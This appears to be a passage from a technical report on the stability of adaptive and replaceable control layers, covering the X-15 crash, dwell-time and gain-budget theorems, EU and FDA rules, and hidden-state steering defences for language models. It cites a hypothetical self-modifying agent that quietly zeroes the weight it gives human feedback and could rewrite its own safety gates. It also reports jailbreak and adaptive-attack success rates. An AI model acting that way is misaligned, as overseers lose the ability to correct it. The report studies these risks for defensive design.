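The best-known failure of adaptive control in service happened on the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft operated by NASA and the US Air Force. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* notes that only the third X-15 had an adaptive flight control system, the Honeywell MH-96.

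NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* describes the flight of 15 November 1967. An electrical disturbance made the aircraft harder to control during the climb. After it peaked at 266,000 feet, its slow drift in heading became a spin. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin but entered an inverted dive at Mach 4.7. As the air grew thicker, the adaptive system made the aircraft oscillate. The aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

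Control surfaces push harder in dense air, so a gain that suits thin air can be too large at lower altitudes, much as k = 25 is too large for the loop with two lags. But the adaptive system was only part of the cause. NASA reports that the accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft veer off its heading through distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo, and that the electrical disturbance had added to his workload. The MH-96 had worked on earlier flights. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a later NASA review, Adams's accident was the only one in aerospace to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

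According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the adaptive system designed for the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket, borrows concepts from the X-15. It gives adaptation a much smaller role. A fixed controller steers the rocket, and the adaptive part scales that controller's gain up or down within set limits. This is projection applied to a single weight, and engineers can analyse the fixed controller by itself. Neither vehicle adapts a neural network, so their record provides little evidence about the deep designs above.

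### Layers that can change their own update rule

All these proofs assume that the rule for changing the weights stays fixed, so they would not apply to a layer that could also edit that rule. In the one-weight example with a = 1, if the layer set g to zero when k reached 0.5, the update would still run at every moment but would no longer change the weight. The weight would stay at 0.5 and the state would grow without limit.

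Some AI agents already revise their own prompts, code, memory or training settings. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that a guarantee that such a system can learn from a limited amount of data, whatever the data distribution, survives self-modification if and only if the family of all models the system could reach has bounded *capacity*. Capacity measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit. For instance, a system that fits polynomials keeps the guarantee if it only switches between training algorithms, but loses it if it also raises the degree whenever that improves its score, with no upper limit.

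One proposal requires every edit to pass two gates. The edit must improve performance on separate validation data by a set margin, and the resulting models must stay within a capacity limit that depends on the amount of data. The capacity limit resembles projection, but it restricts the family of models instead of the weights. The gates guarantee learning, not stability, and only if the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A layer in a feedback loop violates that assumption because its actions affect its data.

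A later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), argues that tests of current behaviour cannot show whether a self-modifying agent will still respond to correction. One example is an agent that gradually reduces the weight its update rule gives to human feedback while continuing to do well at its task. This is the one-weight layer with g set to zero.

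Their experimental evidence is slight. They compared two learners on a synthetic classification task, one that stopped at a fixed training budget and one that continued to more than twice that budget. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. After both received the same corrective training, accuracy rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second, with a reported spread of more than 0.3 points in each case. Neither learner could edit its own rule, so the experiment tests only the effect of prolonged training.

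Wang, Dorchen and Jin point out that a gate offers no protection if the agent can rewrite it, an argument that does not depend on that experiment. They propose enforcing the gate from outside the agent, for example through an external approval system or hardware limits. Projection has the same weakness, because k_max = 15 protects the loop with two lags only if the layer cannot raise the limit to 25.

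## Replacing one version of the layer with another

Many layers do not adapt while they run. Engineers train a new version separately, test it, and install it in place of the old one. Each version has fixed weights, so the proofs for fixed layers apply to it, but they do not cover the switch from one version to another. In an earlier example, alternating between two stable weight matrices made the state grow, and switching between versions of a layer can have the same effect.

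### Two stable versions that diverge in alternation

Take a base system with two state variables, each of which moves to half the other's present value:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + u₁(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + u₂(t).

Version A of the layer adds u₁ = 1.5x₂ and u₂ = −0.5x₁. Version B adds u₁ = −0.5x₂ and u₂ = 1.5x₁. With A, each step multiplies the state by the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). With B, the rows are (0, 0) and (2, 0).

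The base system is stable, and either version of the layer, A or B, brings every state to zero within two steps when used alone. Under A, for example, (0, 1) goes to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0). But if B takes over after the first step, (2, 0) goes to (0, 4). If the versions keep alternating at every step, the state grows by a factor of 4 every two steps and is 1,024 times its starting size after ten steps.

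Version A doubles the deviation and moves it into x₁, which A would clear at the next step. Version B takes over before that happens, doubles the deviation again and moves it into x₂, which only B would clear.

The room cannot fail this way with layers of the form u = −kx, because every stable k shrinks the magnitude of x, the only state variable. The failure requires at least two state variables, but these can include the layer's memory, so it could occur in the room with a recurrent layer.

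### A common Lyapunov function

As with changing weights, the loop stays stable however often engineers replace the layer if a single Lyapunov function V decreases under every version. In the room, V(x) = x² decreases under both u = −0.3x and u = −0.6x, so engineers can alternate between them freely. *Stability of Reset and Impulsive Continuous-time Linear Switched Systems* (2023) notes that such a function does not always exist. Versions A and B have no such function, because V would have to decrease at every step of the alternating run while the state grew without limit.

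Engineers usually look for a quadratic V first, but the versions may still be safe to alternate if they find none. For linear loops, *Stability of Switched Linear Systems under Dwell Time Switching* (Dehghan, 2014) explains that a polyhedral or piecewise quadratic V always exists when the loop is stable under arbitrary switching. A polyhedral function has level sets with flat sides, and a piecewise quadratic function joins several quadratics together.

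An engineer can also certify the first version with some V and then install only versions that make the same V decrease. This allows any number of replacements, but it rejects some good layers because V was chosen to suit the first version.

### Average dwell time

When the versions have no common V, engineers can wait long enough between replacements for the state to settle. Suppose each version p has its own Lyapunov function Vₚ, and each step under that version multiplies Vₚ by at most ρ, with ρ < 1. At a replacement, the proof moves from one function to another, whose value may be higher. Let J be the largest possible increase:

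Vₚ(x) ≤ J V_q(x) for every state x and every two versions p and q.

After t steps and N replacements, the value of the current function is at most Jᴺρᵗ times the initial value of the first function. The loop therefore converges if the decay between replacements outweighs the increases caused by the replacements.

The usual limit on N is an *average dwell time* τ. As *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) defines it, the number of replacements in any period of length T must satisfy

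N ≤ N₀ + T/τ.

With N₀ = 1, replacements must be at least τ apart, which is an ordinary dwell time. A larger N₀ also permits occasional bursts of quick replacements. Substituting the limit into Jᴺρᵗ, with T = t, gives

J^(N₀) × (J^(1/τ) ρ)ᵗ.

This goes to zero if J^(1/τ)ρ < 1, which means

τ > ln J / ln(1/ρ).

In continuous time, with each Vₚ decaying at rate λ, the condition becomes τ > ln J / λ. If V falls by 10% per step and a replacement can raise it fivefold, versions must run for a little over 15 steps on average. If the versions share a common Lyapunov function, J = 1 and any τ above zero satisfies the condition.

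For versions A and B, take V_A = x₁² + px₂² and V_B = px₁² + x₂², with p > 4. A step under A turns V_A into 4x₂², so ρ = 4/p, and J = p. The condition becomes

τ > ln p / ln(p/4).

The bound requires an average dwell time of more than 2 steps for p = 16 and more than 1.43 steps for p = 100. As p grows, the bound approaches 1, which is the exact limit because replacing the layer at every step gives an average dwell time of 1.

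An average is a weaker requirement than a strict minimum, so a value of τ that is safe as a minimum may be unsafe as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) prove this with a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*. The matrices above also show it if version A stays the same and the rows of B become (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). If every version runs for at least two steps at a time, the loop is stable, because two steps of A bring any state to zero. If A instead runs for one step and B for three, repeatedly, the average is still two steps, but the loop is unstable. Starting from (1, 0), three steps of B lead to (0.125, 1.5) and one step of A then leads to (3, 0), so the state triples every four steps. An average of three steps is still too short, since five steps of B followed by one of A multiply the state by 1.25.

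Della Rossa and Tanwani also derive conditions that are necessary and sufficient for stability under an average dwell time, so a Lyapunov proof exists whenever the loop is stable in this sense. Finding one can still be hard. Dehghan's conditions for an ordinary dwell time become less restrictive as the engineer adds quadratic pieces to V, but each piece adds unknowns to the matrix inequalities.

If the new version has memory, that memory needs a starting value. The loop's state then jumps at the moment of replacement, and J has to cover that jump as well. Zero is the safe choice. With any other starting value, the new version's Lyapunov function could be positive when the old loop was at rest at its target, and no finite J would be large enough.

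Dwell time is easy to respect when engineers replace a layer once a month on a machine that settles in seconds. When a computer retrains the layer every few steps, dwell time limits how soon each new version can replace the last. Engineers would then also need values of J and ρ that hold for versions not yet trained.

### The gain budget

Saccani and colleagues give a condition for replacing versions that depends only on gains, so it doesn't require finding a Lyapunov function for each new version. Their layers use internal model control, so if the model is exact, any stable version is safe as long as it is never replaced.

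Replacing the layer reintroduces the feedback. A new version starts with an empty memory and receives the current state as its first input, just as the original version received the starting state. Suppose the room's layer is u = 0.3ŵ, where ŵ is the disturbance estimate. If a program restarts this layer at every step, its only input is the current state, so it computes u = 0.3x. This is the runaway layer from the beginning of the report, even though each new version is identical to the old one.

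Let γ be the gain of the base system and μᵢ the gain of version i, which takes over at time tᵢ. All the μᵢ must stay below some fixed cap μ̄. The designer chooses a sequence of budgets r₁, r₂, … and allows version i to take over only if

γ(μᵢ + 1)|x(tᵢ)| ≤ rᵢ.

If the budgets have a finite sum, the loop is stable after any number of replacements. With base gain 5, layer gain 1 and budget 1, the condition is 10|x| ≤ 1, so the new version may take over only when the state is within 0.1 of its target.

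The proof is simplest if the size of a signal means the sum of its absolute values. Let Xᵢ, Uᵢ and Wᵢ be the sizes of the state, the layer's output and the disturbance while version i runs. The base system responds to its state at the moment of replacement as it would to a disturbance of that size, so

Xᵢ ≤ γ(|x(tᵢ)| + Uᵢ + Wᵢ),

Uᵢ ≤ μᵢ(|x(tᵢ)| + Wᵢ).

Substituting the second bound into the first gives

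Xᵢ ≤ γ(μᵢ + 1)(|x(tᵢ)| + Wᵢ) ≤ rᵢ + γ(μ̄ + 1)Wᵢ.

Adding these up over all versions bounds the size of the whole trajectory by the sum of the budgets plus a multiple of the total disturbance. If both terms are finite, the state converges to the target. When size means ‖·‖, the squares of the budgets must have a finite sum.

The condition holds for budgets of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, but not for budgets that stay at 1 forever. If size is measured by the largest value, as it must be for a disturbance that never stops, the budgets only need to stay bounded. Saccani and colleagues also obtain input-to-state stability if the replacements follow a fixed schedule, every replacement meets the condition, and each budget is a fading multiple of |x(0)| plus a constant multiple of the largest disturbance. The designer must know an upper limit on the disturbance to set these budgets.

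The theorem matters most when replacements never stop. If there are finitely many, the total deviation is finite whatever the budgets, because each version contributes a finite amount. The budgets still limit how large that total can become. For example, a thousand replacements with a budget of 1 each could add up to 1,000.

Like other conditions based on gain, this one is conservative. At x = 10 with no disturbance, the new version u = −0.8ŵ would bring the room to its target in one step, with a trajectory of size 10, but the theorem requires a budget of 5 × 1.8 × 10 = 90.

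### Deciding when to replace the layer

Saccani and colleagues turn the theorem into two algorithms. The *time-scheduled* one tries to replace the layer at fixed intervals:

1. Measure the state and compute the largest gain allowed, rᵢ/(γ|x|) − 1, or μ̄ if that is smaller.
2. If the result is positive, train a new version with that gain limit and install it.
3. Otherwise, keep the old version until the next attempt.

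In the room with a budget of 1, a replacement can have a gain of up to one third when the state is 0.15. When the state is 0.2 or higher, no replacement is admissible. The old version must then keep running with its memory intact, because restarting it would feed it the current state again.

The *state-triggered* algorithm fixes the gain limit in advance, then trains and installs the new version once the state is close enough to the target. With a gain limit of 1, the state must be within 0.1 of the target. This saves computation because the algorithm doesn't train while the state is farther away. If the state never gets close enough, the old version stays in place indefinitely.

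Neither algorithm needs a minimum dwell time. Both can install a recurrent equilibrium network whose training stopped early, because the network's gain bound holds for every weight vector.

Whether replacement is useful depends on the budgets. Suppose the room starts at 10 with an idle layer and no disturbance. With a budget of 1, the state-triggered algorithm first replaces the layer at step 21, when hardly any deviation is left to correct. Saccani and colleagues therefore suggest simulating a typical run in advance and making the budget at each moment a multiple of the state's distance from the target in that run. After the simulation ends, the budgets decay fast enough to keep their sum finite. If the multiple is 10, a new layer of gain 1 can be installed whenever the room's state is no farther from the target than at the same moment in the typical run. After an unexpected shock the state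 is farther away, so the new layer must be weaker or installed later, although this may be when the old one most needs replacing.

### Two simulated tests

Saccani and colleagues tested the time-scheduled algorithm on simulated robots, modelled as point masses with friction. A simple fixed controller stabilised each robot, and the layer was a recurrent equilibrium network with a prescribed gain.

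In the first test, two robots had to pass through a narrow gap without colliding. The program tried to replace the layer every two steps (0.1 seconds), training each new version on three sampled disturbances over the next 25 steps. The test compared this with a single layer trained in advance over all 100 steps by the method of Furieri and colleagues. Over 50 runs, the average loss was 35.1% lower with replacement. It was 40.3% lower when the test included two sudden shocks that were absent from both methods' training.

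In the second test, one robot followed a circular path for 300 steps while avoiding two moving obstacles. The program looked ten steps ahead and attempted a replacement at every step, training each new version for only 100 rounds from the previous weights. The researchers compared it with a fixed layer and with a planner that computed a new sequence of actions at each step and applied only the first. Over 50 runs, replacement gave a lower and less variable cost than either. The paper plots these costs but gives no percentage.

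Both tests support adapting the layer, but neither includes a layer that the program can replace without meeting the gain condition. They therefore do not show how often unrestricted replacement would destabilise such robots, or how much the condition reduces performance. The theorem also assumes an exact model, and Saccani and colleagues leave model error to future work.

### What regulators require when a deployed system changes

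Regulators ask for planning, documentation and evidence when an AI system changes after deployment, but they do not ask for a stability proof in any of the provisions or guidance described below.

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern high-risk systems, which include certain AI safety components of regulated products and AI for sensitive uses, such as biometrics. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Developers of systems that continue to learn in service must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

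Retraining on data that a layer has shaped can produce these effects, which the article calls feedback loops. But the provision covers bias, not a state that diverges or oscillates, and sets no numerical limit. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret robustness more broadly as resilience against disruptions to performance, and find legal shortcomings in the provisions.

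Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. The Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of software architecture as an example. Systems that keep learning do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the initial one. The full wording, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, also requires the technical documentation to describe these changes.

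A gain budget would fit this exemption well, because it defines in advance which versions may take over and when. However, it would cover only stability, while the assessment also covers matters such as accuracy and cybersecurity. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a working group of companies that adopted the Act early complains that the Act's definition of a substantial modification is vague.

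The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements in Article 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation did not postpone Article 43, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Article 43 has little practical effect so far because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and the requirements those systems must be assessed against, do not apply until the 2027 and 2028 dates.

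Systems already on the market before those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing a layer might therefore bring an older system under the rules for the first time. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. For machinery, which includes industrial robots, the Commission must now instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The list of provisions to carry over includes Article 15 but not Article 43.

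In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices seek approval for future changes in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely impact. The FDA issued this final guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the standard is a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The maker can then carry out the planned modifications without a new submission for each. A stability proof is not one of the plan's three elements, but it could be part of the validation for a device that works in a feedback loop, such as one that adjusts a drug dose to a measurement.

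Aviation authorities are more cautious about learning in operation. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, calls for separate safety assurance methods for "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA says engineers can establish the safety of learned AI during design and validation, according to Urban Air Mobility News. Learning AI may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile, according to the FAA's roadmap as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

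European aviation rules are still in preparation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the first proposal from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA (2026) has since extended its draft technical guidance to reinforcement learning and collected comments on the draft until 12 August 2026. That extension does not by itself permit learning in flight, since engineers can train a policy by reinforcement learning in simulation and freeze it before takeoff.

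## Safety layers that steer a language model's hidden states

Unlike a room, whose state is its temperature, a language model has no obvious state or time step. Before applying the earlier theorems, researchers must choose which of the model's numbers to call the state, what counts as a time step, where the correction enters, and what to treat as a disturbance. These choices determine how much a proof can establish about the text the model writes.

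### What counts as state, time, input and disturbance

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long vector called its *hidden state*. The vectors pass through a few dozen network layers. Each network layer adds an update to every vector, partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. After the last network layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

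The computation therefore moves in two directions, through the network layers and along the text, and either can serve as time.

If depth is treated as time, each step goes from one network layer to the next. The hidden states of all the tokens at one layer exactly determine those at the next, so together they form a state in the strict sense. But each layer is a different function, and the run ends after a few dozen steps, so a proof about long-run behavior may be irrelevant. The run also ends before the model has chosen a new token.

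If time is measured in generated tokens, a run lasts as long as the text, and harmful content appears as the run proceeds. However, the latest token's hidden state at one network layer does not determine what comes next, because the model also uses all the earlier tokens and often picks the next one at random. The complete state would be the whole text so far. Linear Semantic Control, an early method of this kind, moves the hidden state at every token into a region marked as safe. Nguyen and colleagues note that its guarantees are only local and that its stability over long texts is an open question.

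Their own method, PID steering, treats the model's successive layers as time steps. BarrierSteer, the method in *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), uses generated tokens as the time steps. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also uses depth as time, but treats it as continuous, which leads to differential equations.

| Method | Time | State | Correction | Disturbance |
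|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID steering | Network layers | Average difference between activations on two sets of prompts | A vector added at each network layer | Differences between individual prompts |
| BarrierSteer | Generated tokens | The latest token's hidden state at network layer 20 | A change to that hidden state | None |
| Barrier-Lyapunov filter | Continuous depth | The vectors of all tokens | A push on the first token's vector | Errors in that push |

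### Steering vectors as proportional control

Nguyen and colleagues start from pairs of prompts, one with a desired property and one without it. Let e(k) be the average difference between their activations at network layer k. The aim is to bring e to zero by adding a vector u(k) to the activations of the undesired prompts. The researchers replace each network layer by its linear approximation around the desired activations, which gives

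e(k+1) = A(k)(e(k) − u(k)) + w(k).

The matrix A(k) describes how, on average over the pairs, a small change to the input of network layer k changes its output. The remainder w(k) appears because the pairs differ both in their errors and in how the network layer responds to them. The equation is accurate only if the two sets of activations are close together or the network layer is nearly linear between them.

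Ordinary steering is proportional control, u = pe. Let M be the largest amplification of any A(k), and let q = M|1 − p|. If q < 1, unrolling the recursion gives

|e(k)| ≤ qᵏ|e(0)| + (largest |w|)/(1 − q).

This is an input-to-state bound like the one for the room, and a constant disturbance again leaves an error. If the activation is a single number with A = 1, w = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the error settles at 0.4.

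PID steering adds two terms:

u(k) = K_p e(k) + K_i (e(0) + … + e(k−1)) + K_d (e(k) − e(k−1)).

The second term, the integral, keeps growing while an error remains. In the example, with K_p = 0.5, K_i = 0.1 and K_d = 0, the integral term grows until it supplies the missing 0.2, and the error goes to zero. If the error starts at 1, it overshoots to about −0.09 before settling at zero, because the integral has accumulated the early errors. The derivative term, with gain K_d, weakens the correction while the error is falling. Nguyen and colleagues prove, for their linear approximation, that the derivative term does not increase the first overshoot.

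Nguyen and colleagues' condition for the integral term, q + MK_i < 1, does not guarantee stability as stated. Suppose each network layer reverses the sign of a deviation, so that A = −1, and take K_p = 1 and K_i = 0.5. Then q = 0 and the sum is 0.5, well below the limit of 1, but the integral term pushes in the wrong direction and the error eventually grows by about 37% per network layer. The published proof misses this case because of a sign error. The condition is sufficient when the deviation is a single number and A is positive. Nguyen and colleagues report that the response along the initial error was never negative in their experiments, but their theorem does not assume this. The theorem for all three terms uses the same condition and needs the same correction.

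Even with that repair, the integral removes the whole error only if A(k) and w(k) settle to constant values as depth increases, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. The disturbance must also lie in directions that the network layer can produce.

The disturbance w also depends on the differences between pairs, which adding the same vector to every prompt cannot remove, so it is less external than its name suggests. Suppose two pairs have errors of 2 and 0, and every network layer multiplies the first error by 1.3 and the second by 0.9. With p = 1, q is zero, the best possible value. The average error falls from 1 to 0.2 at the first layer, but then grows by 10% at each later layer, to 0.22 and then 0.242, because w itself grows. The input-to-state bound still holds, since it only limits the error relative to w. Nguyen and colleagues assume that w is bounded.

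The feedback also operates only while the program computes the vectors from training prompts. In the version used against toxic text, the program measures each average error after applying the corrections at earlier network layers, so the vectors do depend on how the model responds to those corrections. But when a user types a new prompt, the model adds the same stored vectors regardless of that prompt's error. The result therefore describes only an average over the training prompts, not any particular response.

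Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory's predictions for the three controllers by tracking the error along its initial direction in a randomly initialised model with 150 network layers and in a trained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Under proportional control, the error levelled off above zero. Adding an integral term removed this offset but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced.

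They then measured toxicity in continuations of 1,000 prompts. The table compares the unsteered models, sequential Mean-AcT (an earlier proportional method), and PID steering. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Measure | Gemma2-2B: none / proportional / PID | Llama3-8B: none / proportional / PID |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic according to a classifier (%) | 4.17 / 0.68 / 0.51 | 5.80 / 1.21 / 0.72 |
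| Toxic according to a language model (%) | 13.42 / 3.23 / 2.90 | 15.00 / 5.09 / 4.36 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 13.98 / 14.92 / 15.22 | 9.06 / 9.83 / 9.56 |
| MMLU score | 53.1 / 51.8 / 51.3 | 65.3 / 64.2 / 64.5 |

The eightfold reduction in toxicity that Nguyen and colleagues report holds only when measured by the classifier. When they used two language models as judges, toxicity fell by a factor of three to five. Proportional steering alone achieves most of this reduction, and on the judge's measure in the table, the further gain from PID is smaller than the spread between runs. In a separate sweep on Gemma2-2B, toxicity fell sharply as K_i rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off. High values of K_i sometimes raised toxicity again, particularly with K_p = 0, but a small derivative term prevented this.

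Nguyen and colleagues say that choosing the gains one at a time, with stability first, may miss better combinations, and they suggest matrix inequalities as a remedy.

### Learned classifiers as barrier functions

PID steering adds its vectors to both harmless and harmful prompts, but BarrierSteer, like the safety filters described earlier, intervenes only when a learned function indicates danger.

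Tran and colleagues train four small networks, b₁ to b₄, on hidden states from layer 20 of a language model. Training pushes all four outputs to zero or above on safe states and at least one below zero on unsafe states. For each language model, their program collects about 2.75 million hidden states from responses to harmful requests, many of them disguised by attack methods. A separate classifier labels each complete response, and every token in the response gets that label.

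The four functions are then combined into one barrier function,

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(h)) + … + e^(−κb₄(h))),

a smooth function that never exceeds the smallest of the four. If B is non-negative, so are all of them. A large κ keeps B close to the smallest output.

At each token, the program compares the new hidden state hₜ with the previous one. If one of the networks gives a negative output, the program looks for the motion v closest to the actual motion hₜ − hₜ₋₁ that satisfies

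∇B(hₜ)·v + aB(hₜ) ≥ 0.

This is the barrier condition from the section on safety filters, with a setting the strength of the correction. It has an explicit solution. The model continues from

hₜ* = hₜ + c∇B(hₜ), with

c = max(0, −aB(hₜ) − ∇B(hₜ)·(hₜ − hₜ₋₁)) / |∇B(hₜ)|².

For example, let the hidden state be a single number with B(h) = h and a = 0.1. If the state moves from 1 to −1, the rule replaces −1 with 1.1. If it moves from −1 to −2, the rule replaces −2 with −0.8, which is still unsafe.

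Under the theorem, the condition locally preserves the safe set, and outside that set the violation is multiplied by e⁻ᵃ at each step, a reduction of about 10% when a = 0.1. But the rule evaluates B at hₜ while taking its step from hₜ₋₁, and the proof treats these as the same point. If the state moves from −2 to −1, the natural motion already satisfies the condition, so the rule changes nothing and the violation stays at 1. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one update may not bring the state into the safe set.

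A larger gap is that the proof leaves out the language model. Tran and colleagues set the system's own motion to zero and assume that the hidden state moves exactly as the correction directs. In a transformer, information flows from earlier network layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A correction after network layer 20 can therefore affect the next token's state at network layer 20 only by changing which token the model picks. If the model picks the same token anyway, the correction does not change that state, so corrections do not add up from token to token as the equation suggests. Tran and colleagues describe their equation as a local approximation for choosing one correction, and the program checks the hidden state again at each token.

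The experiments do test the text that the model generates. The researchers trained the barriers on 320 harmful behaviours and tested them on 80 others, using nine fixed attack methods and one adaptive attack that optimises its prompts against the defended model. A classifier judged whether the responses were harmful. The table gives percentages without and with BarrierSteer. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems.

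| Model | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Over-refusal | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

BarrierSteer did better against the fixed attacks than SaP, the most similar earlier method. SaP uses linear boundaries and left attack success rates between 5% and 24%. Protection against the adaptive attack was much less consistent. For Gemma with BarrierSteer, that attack's success rate varied by 23 percentage points between runs.

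Tran and colleagues say they used a = 0.01 for these results, but for every model except Qwen, the figures match their separate results for a = 0.1. The difference matters because at a = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more often than with no defence, and 61% of the time on Ministral.

With BarrierSteer, Qwen's arithmetic score fell by almost half. It fell about as far at a tenth of the steering strength, and also under SaP and two methods that steer in a fixed direction, so the strength of BarrierSteer's correction does not explain the loss. Stronger steering did make Qwen refuse more harmless requests, from 29% at a = 0.01 to 60% at a = 0.1.

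The explicit formula makes BarrierSteer fast. A correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, while SaP needs 191 milliseconds for its usual 100 optimisation steps. Generating a full set of responses took 39 seconds with BarrierSteer, 35 without steering, and 102 with SaP.

Tran and colleagues also trained separate barriers for 14 categories of harm. Without steering, 22.8% of Qwen's responses were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%. They present this as evidence that barriers can be combined, but their choice of κ = 0.01 makes that less clear. When all 14 outputs are equal, B is ln(14)/0.01, or about 264, lower than each of them. For example, if all 14 networks score a state at 10, B is −254. The rule may therefore require a very large correction once any one network signals danger.

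With κ = 5 or more, B is much closer to the smallest output, but at least 7.6% of responses were harmful, more than with an average single barrier. The low figure may be due more to the strength of the push than to combining barriers. The published results for this test include no measure of usefulness. In a test on Gemma with four barriers, lowering κ from 100 to 1 reduced the MMLU score from 71 to 44.

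### A filter that keeps a margin

An ordinary barrier function lets the state come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error in the classifier or the model is enough to cross it. Singh and colleagues require a minimum distance instead. Let m be the *clearance*, the toxicity threshold minus the classifier's score for the last token's vector. The filter has to keep m above a chosen margin ε, using

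V(m) = ln(m/(m − ε)).

This *barrier Lyapunov function* grows without limit as m falls towards ε, so any proof that V stays finite also proves that the state keeps the margin. V cannot simply decay to zero, because the score is never negative and m therefore cannot exceed the threshold. Singh and colleagues instead choose a target clearance m_c above ε and require

V′ ≤ −β(V(m) − V(m_c)).

In terms of the clearance itself, this means m′ ≥ r(m), where

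r(m) = β(V(m) − V(m_c)) m(m − ε)/ε.

With ε = 0.1, m_c = 0.3 and β = 2, a clearance of 0.2 must increase at a rate of at least 0.115, while a clearance of 0.4 may decrease at a rate of up to 0.28.

Because the filter acts on the first token and the score depends on the last, the correction works through attention and changes how fast m′ changes, not m′ directly. Let s = m′ − r(m), the amount by which the clearance's rate of change exceeds the required rate. The filter makes the smallest correction that keeps s′ ≥ −s (or a similar limit). If s starts non-negative, it stays non-negative, and the clearance never falls below m_c or its starting value, whichever is lower.

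Unlike the other two proofs, this one contains the full equations of the model's attention and feedforward parts, including how they respond to the correction. In return it needs strong assumptions:

- The classifier's score is smooth, and its gradient is never zero where the trajectory goes.
- A push on the first token can move the last token in any direction. At any given state this holds for almost all attention weights, but engineers would have to check a particular trained model over the whole region it visits.
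- The correction can be as large as necessary, and the filter updates it continuously.
- The clearance starts above ε and is already changing at the required rate or better. The theorem does not cover prompts that fail this test.

The equations are idealised. Singh and colleagues state that the equations omit separate network layers, finite precision, the random choice of tokens, and the rule that a token can draw only on earlier ones.

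The filter was tested on a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle. The last token counts as safe within 60 degrees of a fixed direction, and the margin of 0.1 reduces this to about 53 degrees. Over 150 runs, the median of the smallest clearance in each run was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter, and the state never crossed the boundary with either filter. The tested filter used about 56 times as much control effort as the ordinary one.

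In 1.3% of the runs, the clearance fell below the margin, although the theorem rules this out. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation's finite time steps caused this, because the filter's requirements change very rapidly near the margin, but they have not confirmed this with smaller steps. When an adversary disturbed the correction by up to 0.1, the state crossed the boundary in 18% of runs, compared with 55% for the ordinary filter. With disturbances of up to 0.2, the figures were 65% and 78%. The experiment does not confirm the disturbance limit they derive, and they write that "nothing is claimed for deployed language models".

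### From safe hidden states to safe text

BarrierSteer and the barrier-Lyapunov filter treat a hidden state as safe when a classifier gives it an acceptable score. This can guarantee safe text only if the classifier is right about every state the model can reach. Tran and colleagues say this is unrealistic because the training data are finite, while the number of possible texts is infinite. They add that later layers and the choice of tokens can still turn an accepted hidden state into harmful text.

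The training labels add to the uncertainty. Each token gets the label of its whole response, so a polite opening sentence counts as unsafe if the response later becomes harmful. This may help the classifier recognise harmful responses early, but it also makes the score partly a forecast of how the response would have continued without steering.

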